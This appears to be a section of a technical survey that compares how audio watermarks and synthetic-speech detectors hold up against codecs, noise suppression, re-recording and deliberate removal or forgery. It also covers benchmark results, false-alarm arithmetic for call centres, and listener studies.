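Wen, Innuganti and colleagues (2025) surveyed 22 watermarking schemes in *SoK* and reproduced nine from public code. Five of the nine use neural networks: AudioSeal, WavMark, Timbre, SilentCipher and RobustDNN. The other four, audiowmark, Norm-space, Patchwork and FSVC, follow fixed signal-processing rules. The researchers marked clips of speech and singing, then ran 22 kinds of attack in 109 configurations on more than 200,000 marked clips in total.

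Some attacks change the signal directly, for example by adding noise or compressing the file. Others play the clip through a loudspeaker and record it again. A third group uses AI to rebuild the speech, with voice conversion, which re-speaks a recording in a chosen voice, or with text-to-speech. The attacker never knows which scheme made the mark and can't use its detector.

Each scheme's score is the share of payload bits that its decoder recovers. Guessing would recover about half, and Wen and colleagues count a scheme as surviving if it recovers more than 80%. They applied each signal change at a mild strength, which kept the clip's ViSQOL score at 4 or more out of 5, and at a moderate strength, which let it fall to 3.

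| Scheme | Signal changes survived at both strengths, of 12 | Survived at mild strength only | Longest re-recording distance survived | AI processing, 12 set-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timbre | 10 | 1 | 2.5 m | Survived 6 |
| AudioSeal | 8 | 0 | None | Failed all 4 tested |
| FSVC | 5 | 3 | None | Failed all |
| WavMark | 4 | 6 | 0.5 m | Failed all |
| Norm-space | 4 | 3 | None | Failed all |
| RobustDNN | 3 | 5 | None | Not tested |
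| audiowmark | 3 | 4 | None | Failed all |
| Patchwork | 2 | 7 | 0.5 m | Failed all |
| SilentCipher | 1 | 3 | None | Failed all |

Changing the pitch defeated all nine schemes, and the decoders recovered fewer than 60% of the bits even at the mild strength. MP3 compression, which a podcast host might apply to any upload, defeated WavMark, audiowmark and SilentCipher at both strengths.

The table rates AudioSeal lower than a fact-checker might. AudioSeal failed when Wen and colleagues stretched clips in time, but its developers detected 99% of marked clips after a similar change of speed. Both results can be right, because Wen and colleagues counted recovered bits and the developers counted detections. A fact-checker who only wants to know whether a clip is synthetic doesn't need the bits, but a company tracing a clip to a customer does.

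Studies also disagree about how much a pitch change harms sound quality. Wen and colleagues report ViSQOL scores above 4. Yao, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Black-box Audio Watermark Removal via Diffusion Priors*, also defeated every mark they tested by changing the pitch, but they measured a ViSQOL score of 1.2, and their 16 listeners rated the clips 62 out of 100. The two teams probably changed the pitch by different amounts. Both scores may understate the drawback for a fraudster, since a clone with the wrong pitch sounds less like its target.

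### Re-recording and AI processing

Wen and colleagues re-recorded clips played through a laptop's loudspeaker at three distances. At half a metre, most schemes returned nearly random bits. WavMark's detector still found every mark at that distance but none at 2.5 metres. AudioSeal's detector gave a detection probability below 5% at every distance, so it lost the mark as well as the message. The test used only five clips per scheme, so it can show a large drop in performance but not precise rates.

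Re-recording can also give a cloned voice a genuine signed history. The same step can therefore defeat a signature check and erase most of the watermarks in this test, so one check may not catch a clone that gets past the other.

AI processing cut the share of watermark bits read correctly to about 50% for nearly every scheme, no better than guessing. The exception was Timbre, whose mark is designed to carry over into any voice model trained on marked recordings. When Wen and colleagues trained text-to-speech systems on Timbre-marked speech, the speech those systems generated kept almost all of the mark's bits. Timbre failed when a system imitated a marked clip without such training.

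Wen and colleagues conclude that AI processing doesn't significantly reduce sound quality, but their figures support this only in part. The marked clips averaged 4.17 on PESQ, and the processed ones scored between 1.07 and 2.33. ViSQOL fell from 4.87 to between 1.81 and 4.04. The paper treats any score above half the original as fairly high, which is generous. However, both measures compare a clip with the original, so they penalise regenerated speech that sounds natural but differs in detail. Two of the voice-similarity scores exceed 1, the maximum possible, so that column is doubtful.

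They consider watermarks an unreliable long-term protection, partly because nobody can repair the mark in a clip that is already public. A speech company can still put a better mark in its new clips, as Resemble AI did when it rebuilt PerTh in June 2026.

### Accidental loss through codecs and noise suppression

A neural codec rebuilds speech from a short series of codes, so a watermark survives only if the codes happen to capture it. *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness* (2026) points out that most schemes, including WavMark and SilentCipher, write the mark into the waveform or its spectrogram, where the codec can severely disrupt it. An uploader or caller may not know that an app uses such a codec.

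Yao and colleagues tested MP3 and the neural codec EnCodec on 100 watermarked speech clips. *The Vulnerability of Neural Audio Watermarks Under Speech Enhancement* (Zhong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested EnCodec and a vocoder on 200. Both teams set each detector's threshold so that it would wrongly flag 1% of unmarked clips. The table gives the share of marked clips that the detectors still caught.

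| Scheme | MP3, Yao and colleagues | EnCodec, Yao and colleagues | EnCodec, Zhong and colleagues | Vocoder, Zhong and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 100% | 100% | 100% | 10% or less |
| WavMark | 97% | Under 1% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
| Timbre | 100% | Under 1% | 10% or less | 100% |
| PerTh | 100% | 50% | 60% | 100% |
| SilentCipher | 34% | Under 1% | 10% or less | 10% or less |
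| AlignMark | Not tested | Not tested | 97.5% | 91% |

MP3 compression did little damage to any watermark except SilentCipher. AudioSeal's perfect score on EnCodec is weak evidence of how it would perform on other codecs, since its developers included EnCodec in its training and built it on EnCodec's architecture. *NeuMark* (2026) found that AudioSeal and WavMark do well after conventional processing but degrade severely under neural codecs. The NeuMark watermark, which is designed to fit a codec's internal codes, held up better on average, but one codec with extreme compression strongly weakened every watermark in that test.

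A watermark that survives one neural codec can fail on another. *Cross-Codec Robustness in Speech Watermarking* (2026) reports that the choice of codec in training strongly affects how well a watermark survives codecs not used in training. Training on two efficient codecs together gave promising results on unseen codecs, with little loss of quality. A company using this approach would still have to retest its watermark as new codecs come into use.

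The evidence is thinnest for phone calls. None of the main results in these studies covers G.711, the usual landline codec, or AMR, which many mobile calls use. *VoxWatermark* (Sedaghati, Wang and colleagues, 2026) includes the internet-call codec Opus in its large collection of marked and processed speech, but its detector tests use EnCodec to represent codecs. The closest evidence, as in AudioSeal's original tests, comes from filters. AudioSeal and Timbre both survived the removal of high frequencies in Wen and colleagues' test. It is unknown whether a mark in a clone like the fake Biden message would still be readable in a voter's voicemail.

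Noise suppression is another everyday risk, because a watermark is a faint noise added to speech. Zhong and colleagues ran six speech enhancers, programs that clean up noisy recordings, on clips carrying six different marks. After four of the enhancers, detectors still found the mark in 93% to nearly 100% of clips on average. The other two use a language model to generate new speech, and they removed almost every mark except AlignMark, which survived in 28% of clips with one and 9.5% with the other. If phones and meeting apps adopt enhancers like these two, more marks may disappear by accident.

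*SweepMark* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found much the same for conventional enhancers, most of which removed a mark from fewer than 20% of clips. The exception was AudioMarkNet, which places its mark below 1,000 Hz. Two enhancers removed that mark from 79% to 100% of clips. One older noise-reduction program removed marks from 94% of clips in one speech collection and 64% in another, but it also reduced the sound quality.

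### Deliberate removal

Deliberate attacks succeed far more often, and newer ones do so with less damage to the sound. Li, Grishchenko and colleagues (2025), in *HarmonicAttack*, trained a neural network to remove watermarks. Kumara (2026), in *How Fragile Is Your Watermark?*, examined where each scheme hides its mark and removed it without training a model, a method called structural removal. Yao and colleagues regenerated clips with a diffusion model, which generates audio by removing noise step by step. Zhong and colleagues based an attack on speech enhancement, and Ding and colleagues estimated the sound patterns that don't belong to natural speech.

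| Study | What the attacker needs | Schemes | Result on speech | Quality afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Samples with and without a mark, for training | AudioSeal, WavMark, SilentCipher, AudioMarkNet | 100% success on the first three, 92% on AudioMarkNet | ViSQOL 3.9–4.1 out of 5 |
| Yao and colleagues | Only the marked clip | AudioSeal, WavMark, Timbre, PerTh, SilentCipher | Detection fell from 100% to 0% for all five | Listeners' ratings fell by 0.6–2.7 points out of 100 |
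| Zhong and colleagues | Only the marked clip | AudioSeal, WavMark, SilentCipher, Timbre, PerTh, AlignMark | Strongest version left 6.5% of AlignMark clips detectable, and at most 1.5% for the others | Predicted listener score 4.05 out of 5, ViSQOL 3.5 |
| Kumara | A service that marks the attacker's own audio | Ten, including AudioSeal, WavMark and Timbre | Damaged six, while four resisted | PESQ 3.3–4.2 for the six |
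| Ding and colleagues | The marked clip and public speech recordings | AudioSeal, WavMark, Timbre, AudioMarkNet | Average success of 92% and 96% on two speech collections | Predicted listener score 4.1–4.25 out of 5 |

The papers define success somewhat differently. Li and colleagues counted an attack on AudioSeal as successful when the detector's confidence fell below its threshold, and an attack on SilentCipher as successful when the decoded message no longer matched. Yao and colleagues and Zhong and colleagues measured detection at a fixed false positive rate, which is closest to what a platform would experience. Yao and colleagues had zero detections in 100 clips, which is compatible with a true detection rate of up to about 3%.

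Quality is harder to compare because only Yao and colleagues asked listeners to rate the results. Their figures are the most worrying, since listeners scored the attacked speech at 91 to 96, compared with 92 to 98 for the marked speech. Ding and colleagues relied on automatic scores, some of which rose after the attack. One score for AudioMarkNet clips went from 3.36 to 4.59. Such scores measure how clean speech sounds, not whether it still resembles the original. A separate test with speech-recognition software suggested that the words mostly survived, with an error rate about 3 percentage points higher than on clean recordings.

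A fraudster also needs the clone to keep sounding like its target, and an average quality score can miss a loss of that likeness. Zhong and colleagues note that the enhancers best at removing watermarks also made the voice less like the original speaker's, but they report no figure for this.

Li and colleagues trained their attack network only on read speech with AudioSeal marks, but it also removed WavMark, SilentCipher and AudioMarkNet marks. The best older attack they tried against AudioMarkNet succeeded on 38% of clips. On music, their network removed every mark in the three schemes tested. They attribute these results to a limit common to most schemes, which have to hide the mark where louder sound covers it and so use similar places.

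Kumara measured both whether detectors still found the mark and how much of its message survived. The attack on Timbre cut the share of bits recovered correctly to 63%, but the detector still found a mark in every clip. A checker would learn that the speech carried a Timbre mark but might not learn whose. For AudioSeal, one attack cut detection to 5% and another reduced recovery of the message to chance. For WavMark, only 5.9% of bits were recovered correctly, far below the 50% that guessing would give, so the attack mostly inverted the message instead of scrambling it. A decoder that also checked for inverted messages might recover some of them, though Kumara did not test this.

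Ding and colleagues also tested watermarks meant to protect a person's real recordings. A broadcaster, for example, could mark its presenter's recordings so that a voice model trained on them would produce marked speech. The researchers attacked recordings marked with Timbre and AudioMarkNet, then trained three speech systems on them. The detectors failed to find the mark in 99% to 100% of the speech those systems produced.

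Each team reports its own attack as the strongest or nearly so, and results can change when someone else runs the test. Ding and colleagues retrained Yao and colleagues' diffusion attack on their own data. The attack again defeated AudioSeal and WavMark every time and Timbre in about 95% of clips, but it succeeded on only 14% to 38% of AudioMarkNet clips. Hanqing Guo co-authored the papers by Wen, Yao and Ding, so the studies are not fully independent.

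None of these studies tested SynthID or ElevenLabs' watermark, which mark much of today's commercial speech. Yao and colleagues tested an earlier version of PerTh, which Resemble has since rebuilt. The commercial marks may be stronger than the public ones, or outsiders may have had no way to measure them before SynthID's detector opened to the public.

### Forged and overwritten marks

Sedaghati and colleagues warn that attackers could use forged watermarks to "frame benign users". Forged watermarks could also discredit true evidence. For example, if a newspaper received a genuine recording of a mayor admitting to a bribe, the mayor's staff could add a speech company's watermark to a copy and circulate it. The company's detector would then report that copy as AI-generated.

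The reporter would have some defences. The company could search its logs and find that it never generated the clip, and an earlier signed and time-stamped copy would show that the recording existed without the mark. A member of the public who recorded the mayor on an ordinary phone would probably have no such copy.

An attacker can also overwrite a mark by adding a second one. *Yours or Mine?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested this on AudioSeal, Timbre and WavMark with three kinds of attacker: one who has the scheme's own marking software, one who knows only its general design, and one who knows nothing about it. Overwriting succeeded almost every time in all three cases. The paper treats this as a copyright problem, in which the attacker's message replaces the owner's. For synthetic speech, a forged message could point an investigator to the wrong customer account.

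*Yours or Mine?* uses a loose measure of success, however. It counts a clip as overwritten if the recovered message differs at all from the original, so one wrong bit in sixteen would be enough. AudioSeal's software picks the closest message in use, so it would still identify the original source in some of those clips, but the published success rate doesn't show how many.

*Yours or Mine?* traces the weakness to how designers protect neural watermarks. Older schemes often used a secret key to decide where the mark goes. Asymmetric Phase Coding uses a public key for the same purpose. Most neural schemes have no such key and depend on keeping the trained networks secret. Kerckhoffs's principle in cryptography holds that a system should stay secure even if everything except the key is public. Meta released AudioSeal's network, so anyone can use it to add the mark to a real recording.

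Forging rates on real speech are harder to find than removal rates. Sedaghati and colleagues included forged marks on 200 unmarked clips for each scheme, but they tested the clips with general detectors, which look for any watermark without knowing the scheme. Their figures therefore don't show how often a forgery would fool AudioSeal's or WavMark's own detector.

A good general detector would spare people from trying each company's own tool. Sedaghati and colleagues trained one on six watermarking schemes and tested it on three others. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random marked clip above a random unmarked one, which is 50% for guessing. Their detector reached 88% on familiar schemes and 63% to 64% on unfamiliar ones. Adding noise, changing the speed or passing clips through EnCodec reduced this to about 54%. On one test set of unfamiliar schemes, the detector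 caught only 9% of the marked clips.

A detector can also report a mark that nobody added. In the voice-model test by Ding and colleagues, AudioMarkNet's detector reported its mark in 4% to 9% of the speech from systems trained on unmarked recordings. Wen and colleagues found that the four schemes that give a separate detection signal almost never reported a mark in untouched recordings. A false alarm looks the same as a forgery to the person reading the result, so a company needs to know the false alarm rate before it can investigate forgery.

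### Stronger marks and careless users

Yao and colleagues argue that inaudible marks are inherently vulnerable. Such a mark changes natural speech only slightly, and a model that has learned natural speech tends to remove small changes when it rebuilds a clip. Their proof assumes that most of the mark lies outside the patterns of natural speech. A designer can respond by making the mark louder or more like speech.

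AlignMark was the hardest mark to remove in Zhong and colleagues' tests, but it also altered the sound noticeably more than the other five. Attacks using enhancers that redraw the spectrogram removed almost every other mark but had little effect on AlignMark. Only enhancers that regenerate speech with a language model removed it. PerTh also trades sound quality for robustness. It changes the sound 4 to 10 times as much as the other schemes Yao and colleagues tested, and it was still detectable in 46% of music clips after their attack. Listeners rated its marked speech lowest of the five, but it still scored 92 out of 100, so the difference would hardly matter to most customers.

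In Kumara's tests, AlignMark, VoiceMark, WMCodec and AWARE kept their messages better than the other six. All four work in deeper representations of speech rather than directly in the loudness of particular frequencies. Attempts to damage them lowered PESQ scores to between 1.5 and 2.4, a plainly audible loss of quality. Detection was less consistent, and AWARE's detector found its mark in only 9% of the attacked clips. The study used only simple attacks without training, and Kumara warns that a trained network like the one in HarmonicAttack might defeat the schemes that resisted.

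Even a removable watermark can catch careless misuse. Someone who clones a classmate's voice on a website and posts the clip may never think about watermarks. If the site marks its output, the evidence on MP3 and ordinary noise suppression suggests that many of the better marks would survive the upload. Neural codecs are the main exception. None of the removal studies measured how many people who misuse cloned speech try to remove its mark, so it isn't clear how much misuse these marks would catch.

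In the earlier case, detectors catch about 39% of all clones because only 40% carry a mark. If a third of the people behind the marked clones removed the mark, the figure would fall to about 26%. Those people would probably include most of the organised fraudsters, who have the most to gain from doing so. A bank would therefore lose more of the benefit than a school dealing with a prank, even if both used the same detector.

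## Classifiers that detect synthetic speech

A watermark detector can find a clone only if someone marked it and the mark survived. A classifier looks for traces that speech generation leaves in the sound, so a checker can try it on any clip. But the traces differ from one generator to the next, and echoes and compression can hide them. One detector that made almost no mistakes in a laboratory test did no better than guessing on clips from social media.

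### From sound to score

Most of the strongest detectors have two parts. A large speech model, which its developers first trained on ordinary speech, turns the sound into features, and a much smaller network turns the features into a score. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Teffic-Audio*, describe a detector of this kind that works in three steps:

1. The speech model, w2v-BERT 2.0, describes each short frame of the recording with 1,024 numbers, which also depend on the frames around it.
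2. A pooling layer condenses all the frames into one list. It computes a weighted average and a measure of how much the frames vary, having learned in training which frames deserve the most weight.
3. A small network reduces the list to a number between 0 and 1, the estimated probability that the speech is synthetic.

Training adjusts all the detector's parts together, with the same −log p penalty that AudioSeal uses. The detector learns whatever separates the real training clips from the fake ones, without guidance on which traces matter, so it can also pick up accidental differences such as the microphone used to record the real clips.

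Lin and colleagues' full system has 590 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. AASIST, the free classifier that flagged 99% of genuine air-traffic-control transmissions as synthetic, has only 0.3 million and no pretrained speech model. On 14 public test sets, using one threshold for all of them, the downloadable AASIST had an equal error rate of 32.8%. The same network reached 15.7% when Lin and colleagues trained it on their own data, and their full system reached 1.5%.

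The training data also made a large difference to the full system. Training on a mix of 14 collections of real and fake speech gave an error of 7.2%. Drawing equally from each speech generator, to keep the biggest collections from dominating, cut it to 6.5%, and adding five more collections of genuine speech cut it to 5.4%. The biggest gain came from degrading about half of the training clips with noise, echo, lost packets or compression, including the landline codec G.711, and cut the error to 1.5%. Some of the 14 test sets come from the same collections as the training data, so these figures understate the error on unfamiliar clips.

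### The ASVspoof challenges

The best-known laboratory tests are the ASVspoof challenges, which researchers started in 2015 to protect systems that identify people by voice. Teams train detectors and then use them to score clips from generators that are not in the training data. Earlier editions used genuine speech from about 100 people, recorded in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs echoes. *ASVspoof 2021* (2021) describes how the fourth edition added compression and a separate deepfake task.

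Wang, Delgado and colleagues (2024), in *ASVspoof 5*, describe a much harder test, with genuine speech from a collection of more than 4,000 people who used all kinds of recording equipment. The organisers built it in stages:

1. One group of contributors built speech generators, and the organisers trained stand-in detectors on the output.
2. Another group cloned different speakers, checked how well the clones got past the stand-in detectors, and tuned its generators accordingly.
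3. The tuned generators cloned a further set of speakers for the test. The organisers combined some clones with filters designed to mislead detectors, and compressed many genuine and fake clips with codecs.

The training set contains fake speech from eight generators or variants. The test set has 138,688 genuine clips and 542,086 fake ones, made with 16 other attacks. Teams could enter a closed category, using only the challenge's own data, or an open one that allowed outside data and pretrained speech models.

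Detectors have improved greatly on this test since 2024. In the latest result, Selvarajan, Verma and colleagues (2026) report in *Benchmarking Neural Defend ARCAS 290M* that a model from Neural Defend, a company that sells detection, made 521 errors on the 680,774 clips. The table also includes a commercial detector from Speech DF Arena, a public leaderboard that Dowerah, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) set up.

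| Detector | Equal error rate on ASVspoof 5 |
|---|---|
| RawNet2, the organisers' baseline | 36.0% |
| AASIST, the organisers' baseline | 29.1% |
| Best closed entry, 2024 | 8.6% |
| Best open entry, 2024 | 2.6% |
| Teffic-Audio, July 2026 | 1.4% |
| Modulate's VELMA-2, 2026 leaderboard | 0.38% |
| Neural Defend's ARCAS 290M, November 2026 (vendor's figure) | 0.14% |

The leaderboard may use only part of the test set, so the last few rows are not strictly comparable. The clips and their labels are also now public. Selvarajan and colleagues say they did not tune for particular tests, but a buyer can't check what data any vendor used to train or tune its model.

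A detector's overall error rate can hide much higher error on particular attacks. A system in *Unified Shared Encoder in Spoof-Aware Speaker Verification with Hybrid Wavelet Prompt Tuning* (2026) had an error rate of 3.6% on ASVspoof 5, but its rate on individual attacks ranged from 0.5% to 7.7%. The hardest attack was YourTTS, a free voice-cloning model that the dataset's contributors used without modification. YourTTS also generated almost half of the fakes that ARCAS missed.

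Another limitation of the equal error rate is that its threshold is chosen using the test results, whereas a bank has to set its threshold before the calls come in. The organisers also judged the entries at a threshold they had fixed in advance, and the best open entry then accepted every fake clip as genuine. It had ranked the clips well, but all its scores lay on the same side of that threshold. The team could have fixed this by rescaling the scores, which the organisers encouraged but did not require.

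### Clips from social media

Researchers have known since at least 2022 that detectors perform worse outside the laboratory. *Does Audio Deepfake Detection Generalize?* (2022) tested detectors on real-world deepfakes and found error rates about 200% to 1,000% higher than on ASVspoof 2019. Adding more ASVspoof clips to the training data did not help the best detector, whose error rate stayed at 33%.

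*Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with newer fakes. It used 56.5 hours of audio in 42 languages that social media users and visitors to TrueMedia.org, a fact-checking service, had flagged as possibly fake during 2024. The table gives each detector's AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Detector | ASVspoof 2019 | Deepfake-Eval-2024 | Deepfake-Eval-2024 after further training on part of it |
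|---|---|---|---|
| AASIST | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.91 |
| RawNet2 | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.88 |
| P3, which uses a pretrained speech model | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 |

The best of eight commercial detectors reached 0.93 and classified 89% of the audio correctly. These figures probably overstate its accuracy, because when no source could settle whether a clip was fake, the labellers called it fake only if they heard signs of fakery and at least two commercial detectors agreed. Even after the extra training, the free detectors were 18 percentage points less accurate on clips with background music, mostly because they missed more fakes. Music is common in deepfakes posted online.

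A detector trained on one kind of found audio may do poorly on another. In *Fake Speech Wild*, Xie, Fu and colleagues (2025) collected 254 hours of audio from four media platforms. Adding some of it to their training data reduced the average error across their tests to 3.5%. But in *ML-ITW*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on that collection alone and got an error of 36.8% on their own clips.

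The ML-ITW test set contains real and fake speech of 180 public figures in 14 languages from seven platforms. One detector, which combines a pretrained speech model with AASIST, had an error of 0.15% on ASVspoof 2019, 7.25% on the English clips from the 2022 study and 49.4% on ML-ITW. It classified only 56% of the English clips correctly at its usual threshold, which did not suit that audio. The best of eight training sets lowered the ML-ITW error to 27.7%.

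ARCAS does much better by the vendor's own figures, with an error of 11%. At its normal setting it caught 79% of the fakes in ML-ITW and wrongly flagged 4.3% of the genuine clips. It caught 97% of the Spanish fakes but only 23% of the Russian ones, though there were just 44 of those. Lowering the threshold would catch few of the missed fakes, since the typical one scored 0.007 on a scale from 0 to 1.

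### New generators, codecs and echoes

New generators make detectors less accurate even when the audio hasn't been on social media. *SpeechFake* (2025), which covers about 40 generation tools, found that detectors trained on a single generator did well on that one and inconsistently on others. Selvarajan and colleagues cite a detector from the same work whose error was 3.5% when trained on SpeechFake and 23.8% when trained on ASVspoof 2019. The detector that Müller and Choong tested alongside human listeners was likewise only about 84% accurate on the two generator families where it did worst.

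Test collections lag behind speech generators. *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) notes that none of three widely used collections, including Deepfake-Eval-2024, contains speech from recent generators such as Dia2 or Maya1. Some detector vendors do catch up. On the leaderboard for CodecFake, a collection of speech rebuilt by neural codecs, an older Resemble AI detector had an error of 33% and a newer one had 2.7%.

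Compression used to be a serious problem. In *Which Acoustic Features Survive Compression?*, Sukhdeve, Storey and Imtiaz (2026) found that telephone codecs more than doubled the error of a simple detector that relies on 36 hand-picked measurements of the voice. The best pretrained detectors are now barely affected by the ordinary codecs in ASVspoof 5. Echoes are still difficult, as Dowerah and colleagues showed by running an open detector called XLSR+SLS on LibriSeVoc, a collection of real and rebuilt speech, with echo, noise or music added.

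| Change to the sound | Detector | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telephone codecs | 36-measurement detector, Sukhdeve and colleagues | 9.5% | 23.5% |
| AMR mobile-phone codec, low bandwidth | ARCAS, vendor's figure | 0.05% | 0.13% |
| Opus internet-call codec, low bandwidth | ARCAS, vendor's figure | 0.05% | 0.29% |
| Background music | XLSR+SLS | 2.0% | 6.9% |
| Background noise | XLSR+SLS | 2.0% | 9.1% |
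| Room echo | XLSR+SLS | 2.0% | 21.4% |
| Playing through a loudspeaker and re-recording | ARCAS, vendor's figure | 0.15% | 16.3% |

The most worrying row is re-recording, which can also give a clone a genuine signed history and wipe out most watermarks. ARCAS caught 99.8% of the original fakes in this test but only 57.6% after re-recording, while it still passed 99.4% of the re-recorded genuine clips. A detector trained on re-recordings made for the same test made almost no errors in familiar conditions, but had an error rate of about 12% with new speakers, generators and devices.

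Neural codecs also make it unclear what should count as fake. Some datasets label a real person's recording as fake once a neural codec has rebuilt it. ARCAS flagged 98.6% of such clips in a dataset covering 31 codecs, which counts as success in that test. If a calling app used one of those codecs, the same flags would be false alarms about human callers. In *Neural Audio Codec for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) found that two neural codecs at low bit rates mainly harmed recognition of genuine speech, whereas another mainly made fakes harder to catch. They also retrained a codec so that its output interferes less with detectors.

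### Short clips and single words

A detector on a phone call has to decide before the caller talks someone into a payment. Most research systems analyze about four seconds of sound at a time, and many assume that the whole file is available. *Audio Deepfake Detection at the First Greeting* (2026) presents a small detector for clips of half a second to two seconds that are degraded by codec compression and lost packets. The detector outperformed nine existing ones in those conditions.

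A forger may need to change only one word of a recorded interview. ARCAS gives one verdict for each file, so the genuine speech around the forged word can outweigh it. In one collection, ARCAS detected 99.97% of wholly synthetic clips, 65% of clips that were a quarter to a half synthetic, and 4% of clips that were less than a tenth synthetic.

In another collection, editing software had replaced one word in each recording. ARCAS caught 31% to 37% of these edits, depending on the software. When the software had passed the whole file through its neural codec, ARCAS caught every edit, so it was responding to the codec and not to the changed word. Selvarajan and colleagues recommend checking such recordings segment by segment, which might catch a forged answer in the mayor's interview that a whole-file check would miss.

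These tests use fixed sets of fakes, so they also give little evidence of how a detector would perform against an attacker who keeps adjusting a clone until that detector passes it. ARCAS did well against the misleading filters in ASVspoof 5, but the people who built those filters were targeting other detectors. Selvarajan and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not measure resistance to an attacker who adapts to ARCAS itself.

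### Rare clones and false alarms

Even a good detector can be of little use if clones are rare. Suppose a call centre takes 100,000 calls a day, 10 of them from clones, and its detector catches 95% of clones and wrongly flags 5% of genuine calls. It will catch 9 or 10 clones and wrongly flag about 5,000 genuine calls, so only about 1 flagged call in 530 will be a clone.

Lowering the false positive rate helps far more than catching more clones. Even catching every clone would hardly help, because only about 1 in 500 flags would be correct. The table holds the share of clones caught at 95%.

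| False positive rate | False alarms a day | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5,000 | 1 in 530 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 1 in 106 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 1 in 12 |
| 0.01% | 10 | About half |

If a person needs five minutes to check each flag, checking the flags in the first row takes more than 400 hours of work a day, and checking those in the third row takes about 9. When 529 out of 530 flags are wrong, staff will soon stop taking the warning seriously, or will treat thousands of honest customers as suspects.

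The main score in ASVspoof 5 depends heavily on how rare fakes are assumed to be. It is the share of fakes accepted plus β times the share of genuine clips rejected. The organisers assumed that 5% of clips are fake and that accepting a fake is ten times as bad as rejecting a genuine clip, which gives β = (1/10) × (0.95/0.05) = 1.9. If one call in 10,000 were a clone, β would be about 1,000, and a different detector might score best.

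A call centre can also raise the share of clones among the calls it checks. Suppose only 2,000 of the 100,000 callers ask to move money or reset a password, and all ten clones are among them. If the detector checks only those calls, a 5% false positive rate produces about 100 false alarms, and 1 flag in 12 is correct. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% on all calls would give the same result, but checking fewer calls lets the centre use the detector it already has.

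A call centre can't rely on false positive rates from tests, because the rates depend on who is calling. ARCAS flagged none of 10,573 genuine English recordings in one collection. In another, covering eight languages, it flagged 22.3% of genuine Polish speech and at most 4.4% of genuine speech in any other language.

Running a detector throughout a call gives it more chances to make an error. A five-minute call contains 75 four-second stretches. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 7% of genuine calls would trigger at least one. Errors within a call are probably not independent, and a product can wait for several suspicious stretches before it warns anyone. The rates per clip and per call can still differ, so buyers should ask which one a vendor is quoting.

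### Detectors on live calls

Companies already sell detectors to call centres. *Hydaway introduces real-time enterprise audio deepfake detection* (Jadhav, 2026) reports the launch of one such product in July 2026. The company says the product analyses the sound's frequency patterns, the rhythm and melody of the speech, compression traces and signatures of particular generators. Pindrop, which traced the fake Biden message to ElevenLabs, and Whispeak, a smaller company, offer their detectors as services that other software can call.

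Public evidence of how well these products work is weaker than their marketing suggests. *Neural Defend Ranks #1 in Global Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* (2026) notes that vendors often quote accuracy on private test sets without saying how many clips or which generators the sets contain. Resemble AI's *Audio deepfake detection benchmark results how 8 systems performed in 2026* adds that vendors often know the test data and can train on it. Both companies sell detectors and have an interest in the leaderboard they recommend instead, but the criticism is fair.

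Podonos, a voice technology company, runs that leaderboard and keeps the labels of its test clips private so that vendors can't tune their products to them. The first round of its *Automatic Deepfake Audio Detection Benchmark*, in May 2026, compared four commercial and four free detectors, and those of Resemble AI and Aurigin AI were more than 96% accurate. Biometric Update's *Aurigin AI shows top tier audio deepfake detection accuracy* reports that Aurigin's detector had an accuracy of 96.75% and a false positive rate of 1.5%. If half of the test clips were fake, it caught about 95% of them. In the call centre above, it would raise about 1,500 false alarms a day, and 1 flag in 159 would be correct.

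The ranking has changed quickly. Within weeks, Podonos' *Audio Deepfake Detection Benchmark* had grown to 16 detectors, including Pindrop's and Whispeak's. The top detectors now had similar scores, and the free detectors had fallen further behind. First place changed hands three times in the first five releases. By November, ARCAS led 28 systems with 99.93% accuracy, according to Neural Defend. A buyer who signed a three-year contract with the top-ranked vendor in May would have had the best detector for less than a year.

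Accuracy that high on a private test is much stronger evidence than a vendor's own trial, but the test still used recorded clips. To show that a detector's false positive rate is below 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 genuine calls with no false alarms. Call centres have that many calls, and a trial on their own lines would include their customers' accents, phones and background noise. None of the tests described here was a trial of this kind.

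Correctly flagging a synthetic voice also does not establish whether the call is legitimate. McConvey (2026) reports in *The agentic caller always rings at scale* that the detection company Reality Defender has warned about AI callers that imitate customers and take up support staff's time. Other AI callers may have a customer's permission, and some people speak through a synthetic voice because of illness. A classifier would be right to flag all of them, so the call centre still has to find out whether the caller has permission to use the account.

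## What listeners believe, with and without labels

People have to interpret the results of signature checks, watermark detectors and classifiers. A phone could warn its owner about a cloned voice, and a news site could print "AI-generated" under a clip, but neither helps if people ignore or misread the notice. Researchers have measured how well people judge voices by ear, and what changes when they are given a label that says where the audio came from. The studies of unaided listening are large, but the label experiments on audio are small, and the larger label experiments use video, images or text chat.

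### Growing doubt about real speech

Müller and Choong's listening study, the largest on fake audio so far, was an online game. In each round, a player hears one English clip, can replay it as often as they like, and calls it real or fake. Half the clips are real. The rest come from 138 speech systems, and the game plays the easily recognised systems less often. After each answer, the player sees whether they were right and a classifier's result for the clip. Müller ran the same game with other colleagues in 2021, so the two sets of results can be compared.

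| | 2021 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Players | 472 | 1,768 |
| Judgments | 14,912 | 35,532 |
| Speech systems | 13 | 138 |
| Fake clips judged correctly | 72.9% | 71.2% |
| Real clips judged correctly | 72.7% | 64.1% |

Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, while accuracy on real clips fell by 8.6 percentage points. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing signs of synthesis but have come to distrust genuine recordings.

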